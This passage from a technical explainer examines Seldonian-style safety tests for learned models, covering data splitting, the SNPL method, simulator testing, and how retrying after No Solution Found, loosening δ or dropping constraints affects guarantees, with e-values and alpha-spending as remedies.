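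In a second experiment, the researchers kept the training set at 72,000 samples, with 4,000 reserved for the safety test, and tried five harm thresholds from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF's model met all five, whereas the model from Safe RLHF failed the two strictest. The researchers ran only one trial at each threshold. They also varied the amount of harm allowed rather than δ, so the experiment can't show how a higher confidence level would affect the data needed or the solutions found.

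Comparisons with other methods give a better reason to think the safety test matters. In the grade study, Thomas and colleagues compared their algorithms with two fairness algorithms, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. Both always returned a model, and each broke at least one of the five rules. On small data sets they often broke even the rules they were built to enforce. In the insulin simulation, the algorithm without a safety test often recommended treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised it.

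### Reusing the data instead of splitting it

Splitting the data leaves fewer records for each step, and Cho and colleagues tried to avoid it. They wanted to text users who would be more likely to stay if they received messages. They required that retention not fall and that the cost of messages not rise by more than half, with a failure probability of 0.1 covering both limits jointly. They had 2,949 candidate policies and about 13,000 records for choosing and testing, and the effects were tiny compared with the noise. For some policies, the estimated distance from a limit was less than a hundredth of a standard error.

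The SNPL method borrows its main idea from differential privacy. It computes a confidence bound for each policy, adds random noise to both the bound and the passing threshold, and shortlists up to ten policies that pass. The noise limits how much any single record can influence the shortlist, so the algorithm can test the shortlisted policies on the same records at a slightly stricter level. With the experiment's settings, the correction lowers the allowed failure probability δ from 0.1 to about 0.08. In return, all the data can be used for testing. This tradeoff is worthwhile when the data requirement depends only on the logarithm of δ, because the stricter level then requires little extra data.

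The experiment used 300 simulations at each data size, drawing records with replacement from the 13,000. With bounds valid for any sample size, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3 per cent of runs at 12,000 records. The best competing method did so in at most 34 per cent. The competitors were a Bonferroni correction over all the policies and three versions of data splitting, which used 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the records to choose a policy and the rest to test it.

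The width of the bounds explains only part of that result. For the same noise, the main term in Bonferroni's allowance is about 39 per cent larger than SNPL's, a modest increase for testing 2,949 policies. When 75 per cent of the records go to the test, the allowance under splitting is about 12 per cent smaller than SNPL's. Splitting probably did worse because the remaining quarter of the data was too little to find a policy that would pass. Cho and colleagues show a run in which the chosen policy looked safe on the first part of the data and failed the test on the second.

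SNPL did much worse when the effects were easier to see. In a synthetic test with 1,000 records and 2,500 policies, it returned a new policy in 20 per cent of runs, compared with 54 per cent for Bonferroni and 51 per cent for splitting with a quarter of the data used for selection. The rate for splitting fell to 40 per cent when half the data was used for selection, and to 21 per cent when three quarters was. When a good policy is easy to recognise, most of the data should go to the safety test, as in the 20/80 split that Thomas and colleagues used.

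SNPL also doesn't eliminate splitting entirely. The company had used most of the data set's roughly 1.2 million records to construct the 2,949 policies, so those records could not be used to test them.

With approximate bounds and 500 records or fewer, splitting that kept only a quarter of the data for testing had an error rate of up to 44 per cent. Cho and colleagues calculate this rate only among runs that returned a new policy, so it can exceed 10 per cent without violating a guarantee that covers all runs.

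### When a simulator supplies the data

A designer with a good simulator can generate as many records as a strict level needs, but doing so takes more computing time. Curcio and colleagues set δ at 1 per cent and allowed a controller to violate its requirements in at most 1 per cent of scenarios. Their algorithm trains a controller on a few scenarios, then tests it on random new ones. If it finds failures, it adds them to the training scenarios and trains again. It accepts a controller only after a test without failures, and stops without accepting one if it runs out of computing time first.

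At these values, the zero-failure rule requires 459 scenarios without a violation in a single test. Curcio and colleagues report that their accepted controllers passed well over 1,000 in a row. Lowering δ to 0.1 per cent would raise the requirement to 688, while lowering the permitted share of violations to 0.1 per cent instead would raise it to 4,603.

The hardest task was to make a simulated humanoid run without falling. Training took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or about 10,900 processor-hours. The standard methods in the comparison took 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics processor but gave no guarantee. Much of the difference comes from the training method, which is less efficient than the standard ones, so δ does not account for all of it.

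The guarantee added something the standard methods lacked. When Curcio and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 25 publicly available controllers, checking only for unsafe states such as falls, just 6 passed. Their test shows with 99 per cent confidence that their own humanoid fails in at most 1 scenario in 100, so they go too far in describing it as guaranteed never to fall.

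## Changing the level or trying again after No Solution Found

Suppose the clinic sets δ₁ at 0.01 and its candidate prevents 1.5 lows per 100 days in the 1,600 safety records. With the standard deviation of 0.314 from the earlier examples, the t bound on g₁ is +0.003, so the program returns No Solution Found. At δ₁ = 0.05, the bound would have been −0.002 and the candidate would have passed constraint 1. Staff who learn this will be tempted to enter 0.05, loosen a rule, or run the program again, each of which affects the guarantee differently.

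### A looser level for the same candidate

Suppose the staff test the same candidate on the same data at δ = 0.01, then 0.05, then 0.10, and stop at the first pass. Raising δ lowers the upper confidence bound, so any candidate that passes at 0.01 or 0.05 would also pass at 0.10. The three tries accept exactly the candidates that one test at 0.10 accepts, so the failure probability is at most 0.10.

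If the staff would raise δ as far as 0.10 after a failure, the limit on the error rate is 0.10, even if the candidate passes on the first try and they report 0.01. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025) make this point in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* about an epidemiologist who waits for the p-value and then claims significance at that level. If the epidemiologist would accept any p-value up to 0.10, the true error rate is 0.10. Outsiders cannot check what someone would have done, so before the first run the staff should write down the highest level they would accept. If they would keep raising δ until something passed, no useful limit applies.

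Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, measures how misleading the reported levels are by counting each failure as 1 divided by the level reported. A failure at 0.01 counts 100, and one at 0.10 counts 10. With a level fixed in advance, the average over all runs is at most 1. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a candidate just over the borderline. About 10 of these candidates pass at 0.01, another 40 at 0.05 and another 50 at 0.10, so the average is

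(10 × 100 + 40 × 20 + 50 × 10) / 1,000 = 2.3.

In *Choosing alpha post hoc*, Hemerik and Koning (2024) get 1.9 for a researcher who picks between 0.005 and 0.05. They worry about fields with more than one accepted standard, where a researcher can choose a journal to suit the p-value. Users of Seldonian software face a similar temptation, because the published examples use such different values of δ.

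All this assumes that the candidate stays the same. If the staff rerun the program with a larger δ, candidate selection may pick a less cautious model, because it searches for one that will pass at the new level. If three runs test three different candidates on the safety data, the limit is the sum of their δ values, 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.16.

### New candidates on the same safety data

A refused user can easily break the rule that the safety data must play no part in choosing the candidate.

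Suppose a candidate causes 72 extra lows in the safety data and prevents 88. At δ = 0.05 its bound is +0.003, so it fails. The staff look through the records and find that Saturdays went badly, with 14 extra lows and only 4 prevented. They change the candidate to follow the current model on Saturdays and test it again on the same records. It now causes 58 extra lows and prevents 84, and its bound is −0.004, so it passes. If Saturdays were bad only by chance, the change does not make an unsafe candidate safe. People who look at enough days, age groups and meal sizes will nearly always find a pattern like this, and the guarantee does not account for that search at any value of δ.

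UMass therefore tells users to use entirely new data in the safety test when they try again after No Solution Found. This is the safest rule, but it is stricter than necessary if the user has learned only that the first candidate failed. The user would then have proposed the same second candidate after any failure, so that choice does not depend on the safety data. Two attempts at 0.025 each then have a total failure probability of at most 0.05. The same bound applies if the user reruns the program with a new random split of the same records.

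*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) builds on this idea for developers who keep proposing changes to a model. Its procedures release a single bit per test, approved or not approved, and control the probability of ever approving an unacceptable change.

If the software tells the clinic's staff which constraints a refused candidate failed, a simple division of δ gives each test a smaller share. With three constraints, a refused candidate can fail in seven combinations, and the staff might propose a different second candidate for each. The division then has to cover eight possible candidates instead of two, so each test's share of 0.05 falls from 0.025 to about 0.006. For three attempts there are 57 possible candidates, and the share falls from 0.0167 to 0.0009.

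### New attempts with new data

New safety data prevent the leak, but each attempt is still another chance to return an unsafe model. If every attempt produces a borderline candidate, the probability that at least one of ten attempts at δ = 0.05 returns an unsafe model is about 0.40, the same as for ten independent violations. For a clinic that tries once a month for a year, the probability could reach 0.46. Constraints 1 and 2 add a further risk because they compare each candidate with the current model, so once the clinic adopts an unsafe model, the next candidate is compared with that unsafe model.

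The usual repair is a budget. Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference*, describe the version that medical statisticians call alpha-spending, which researchers used in monitoring Covid-19. The analyst fixes a total and decides in advance how much of it each analysis may use. The clinic could give its first attempt half of 0.05 and each later attempt half of what remains. The total never exceeds 0.05, however many attempts follow. If each attempt has 1,600 new safety records and a candidate that truly prevents 2 lows per 100 days, the chances of passing constraint 1 are:

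| Attempt | δ for this attempt | Total used so far | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.0063 | 0.0438 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.0031 | 0.0469 | 0.43 |

The clinic has about a 95 per cent chance of success within three attempts. If it had waited for all 4,800 records and tested once at 0.05, its chance would have been over 99 per cent. The budget is worth this lower chance if an early success matters, since 72 per cent of good candidates pass at the first attempt. Chugg and colleagues object that each analysis loses power and that the analyst can run only a few planned analyses. Halving does not require a fixed number of attempts, but later attempts soon have little chance of success.

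### Dropping or loosening a constraint

Suppose the candidate's p-values for the three constraints are 0.001, 0.02 and 0.20. At δ = 0.05 it fails only the test for constraint 3, which limits the error gap between men and women, and the staff adopt it anyway. They have no guarantee that the gap is within the limit, although the failed test does not show that the gap is too large.

They can still make claims about the blood-sugar constraints. Each claim on its own has at most a 5 per cent chance of being false, but with three constraints the chance of at least one false claim can reach 15 per cent. Holm's procedure, a standard method that Hartog and Lei (2026) extend in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, keeps that chance to at most 5 per cent. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first failure. Here 0.001 and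 0.02 pass, so the clinic can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the model meets both blood-sugar constraints. Comparing every p-value with 0.05/3, or about 0.0167, would have supported only the first claim.

This covers the candidate the clinic has already tested. If the staff delete constraint 3 and run the program again, candidate selection no longer favors a small gap, and the new candidate's gap may be much larger.

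Loosening a tolerance after seeing the result weakens the guarantee less than loosening δ does. Suppose the software computes an upper confidence bound of 0.07 on the gap. The bound is below the true gap with probability at most 0.05, whatever tolerance the clinic chose. The staff can therefore raise the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.07 after seeing the result, and the chance that the true gap exceeds the new tolerance is still at most 0.05. If they would have loosened whichever of the three rules failed, they must add the three values of δ to bound the chance of error. They also have to explain why 0.07 is acceptable now when it was not before.

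The calculation changes when the user picks the model and the tolerance together. Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* with a system that lists the objects in a photograph. They chose its threshold to balance missed objects against false alarms on a few hundred images, then used the same images to compute a limit on the miss rate with δ = 0.1. The true miss rate exceeded the limit in 14 per cent of repetitions.

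Their remedy is a bound that holds for every threshold at once, so the user can choose any of them afterwards. If raising the threshold can only reduce misses, the allowance for chance is

√( ln(e/δ) / (2n) ),

where e is the constant 2.718. Hoeffding's allowance for one fixed threshold has ln(1/δ) in place of ln(e/δ). At δ = 0.05 the new allowance is about 15 per cent larger, which a third more records would offset. That seems a low price for a free choice among all the thresholds, but it depends on having a single setting that moves the loss in one direction. The clinic's CR and CF do not work that way.

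### Levels chosen after seeing the data

Some users have good reasons to change δ after seeing the results. In *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, Grünwald (2022) imagines a vaccine trial whose organisers planned to vaccinate people over 60 if it succeeded. The evidence is very strong and the virus spreads faster than expected, so they consider vaccinating everyone over 40. A mistake would now do more harm, so they need a stricter level than planned. Grünwald shows with a numerical example that using ordinary p-values for such decisions can make the expected loss three times what the organisers meant to allow.

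The proposed solution is the e-value. In the safety test, this is a nonnegative number e that the software computes from the safety data by a rule fixed in advance. If the candidate violates the constraint, the average of e over possible data sets must be at most 1. A large e is therefore evidence that the candidate is safe.

The hospital that wants to miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 malignant tumours could start at 1, multiply by 0.9995/0.999 for each tumour its network detects, and halve the result for each one it misses. If the true miss rate is 1 in 1,000, each tumour leaves the average unchanged, since

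0.999 × (0.9995/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.5 = 1.

The average falls at higher miss rates. The hospital would need 5,987 tumours without a miss to reach e = 20, twice as many as under the zero-failure rule. But a single miss would add only about 1,385 tumours to that number instead of ending the test.

Markov's inequality connects e to δ. If an unsafe candidate had an e of 20 or more on over 5 per cent of data sets, those data sets alone would push the average above 1. In general,

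Pr(e ≥ 1/δ) ≤ δ · E[e] ≤ δ.

So 1/e behaves like a p-value, and accepting a candidate when 1/e ≤ δ is a valid safety test at any δ fixed in advance.

It also allows a level chosen afterwards. Let δ̂ be whatever level the user settles on, and let F be 1 if the algorithm returns a violating model and 0 otherwise. An unsafe candidate passes only if e ≥ 1/δ̂, so F/δ̂ is never larger than e, and

E[F/δ̂] ≤ 1.

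This average was 2.3 for the clinics that tried three levels. Hemerik and Koning show that it is infinite if a user chooses δ̂ by searching for the smallest level that an ordinary p-value allows. Chugg and colleagues simulated such a search 1,000 times and found an average of 7.089 for a standard confidence interval and 0.532 for one based on e-values.

The e-value guarantee limits an average in which a failure counts for more when the user claimed a stricter level. This weighting makes sense if people take bigger risks based on stricter claims, as in the vaccine example. The guarantee does not ensure that tests reported at 0.01 pass an unsafe candidate at most 1 per cent of the time. Koning considered requiring such a limit for every reported level and found that no useful test could meet it. If the user never reports a level above 0.10, the e-value guarantee also implies a failure probability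 of at most 0.10, but an ordinary p-value gives that too.

Koning proves that a p-value is valid for a level chosen afterwards if and only if its reciprocal is an e-value, so no better tool can provide the same guarantee. However, *Hypothesis testing with e-values (2024)* notes that there may be other ways to define this kind of validity.

Using e-values reduces power. In Koning's comparison of two normal distributions one standard deviation apart, the ordinary test at 0.05 requires the data to be about 3.14 times as likely under one as under the other, while the e-value test requires them to be 20 times as likely. Grünwald finds that a 95 per cent interval based on e-values is about 1.4 times as wide as the standard one, so matching the standard width would take nearly twice as many records.

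For the clinic, a suitable e-value is a one-sided version of one that Chugg and colleagues study:

e = exp(λT − λ²/2).

T is the number of standard errors by which the sample average lies below zero, and λ is a number the designer fixes beforehand. The formula holds approximately in large samples, so the algorithm would be quasi-Seldonian. With λ = 2.45, the best choice if the user is likely to settle on 0.05, a candidate that truly prevents 2 lows per 100 days has these chances of passing with 1,600 records:

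| Level | T needed, t bound | Chance of passing | T needed, e-value | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 0.59 | 3.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 1.65 | 0.82 | 2.45 | 0.54 |
| 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.90 | 2.16 | 0.65 |

The candidate at the start of this section, with 1.5 fewer lows per 100 days, has a p-value of 0.028. Its e-value is only 5.4, so it passes only at levels of 0.19 or higher. A clinic that can commit to one level in advance should use the ordinary test.

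E-values have an advantage when the clinic tests the same candidate again, because e-values from independent data can be multiplied. If 1,600 new records give the same result, the product is about 29 and the candidate passes at 0.035. The candidate would have failed two separate t-tests with a budget of 0.025 each. A single t-test on all 3,200 records, planned from the start, would have given a p-value of about 0.003.

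None of this fixes the leak in the Saturday example. With an e-value, users can choose the level after seeing the data, but the candidate must still be fixed before anyone sees the data.

### Adding records and reusing them

Instead of testing each new batch separately, the clinic might add new records to the old ones and test the same candidate again. With an ordinary bound at a fixed δ, a borderline candidate would eventually pass if the staff kept adding records and checking. A confidence sequence prevents this. It is a series of upper confidence bounds that all hold together:

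Pr(g(θ) ≤ Uₙ for every sample size n) ≥ 1 − δ.

The staff can check the bound after every record and stop when it reaches zero. Each bound has to be looser than an ordinary one, and the difference grows slowly with n.

The hospital's running product works in the same way. With δ fixed at 0.05, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 0.05 if the network misses too many tumours. Hartog and Lei distinguish between acting on the product's highest value so far and choosing the level late. The hospital can do the first if the level is fixed. If it chooses the level late, it has to use the value at the moment it stops, even if an earlier value was higher.

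A reusable holdout addresses the harder problem of testing new candidates on old data. The user can query the safety data only through software that adds a little random noise to each answer, much as SNPL does within a single run. UMass suggests confidence sequences and reusable holdouts for reusing data after No Solution Found, but lists the problem as unsolved.

### What to tell a refused user

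The other open problem is making the refusal more informative. UMass suggests that the algorithm could report, for example, an estimate of how much more data it needs, or that the constraints conflict. At present the user has to work out what to do next. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, the practitioner decides, and may go back to the base model.

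Using the safety data to explain a No Solution Found result makes those data less suitable for another test. Using the candidate data instead avoids this problem. For example, the software could repeat candidate selection as if the safety test had ten times as many records. If it then finds a model that is predicted to pass, more data would probably help. If it finds none, the constraints may conflict.

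Forecasting how many records the clinic needs is harder this way. If the true improvement is 1.5 lows per 100 days, the clinic needs about 3,750 safety records for a 90 per cent chance of passing at 0.05. But an estimate of 1.5 from 400 candidate records has a standard error of about 1.6, so the true improvement could easily be 3.1, which would need only about 900 records, or zero, in which case no amount of data would confirm an improvement. Candidate selection also usually overestimates the improvement, which would make the forecast too low.

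The software should therefore ask whether the user will collect new safety data before showing the test results. If so, it can show everything, including the bounds and which constraints failed. For a clinic that planned several attempts with a total δ of 0.05, the message might read:

> This attempt did not produce a new model, so your current dosing model stays in use. The records do not give strong enough evidence that the proposed model keeps all your rules, though it may still keep them. Before you started, you accepted that at most 5 in 100 clinics like yours would receive a bad model, counting all attempts. This attempt used half of that allowance, and the next can use a quarter, so the next will need stronger evidence. If you will collect new records for the next test, you can open the full results now. Once you open them, you cannot use these records for another test.

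Nobody has tested this wording on users. The message should also show whether the current model appears to meet any absolute limit, such as the limit on the error gap.

The budget works only if the software stores the total before the first run and counts every attempt, including those under a new project name or with one rule removed. Koning points out that outsiders usually cannot verify whether someone chose a level before or after seeing the data. A log that the clinic cannot edit would let a patient or a regulator check this.
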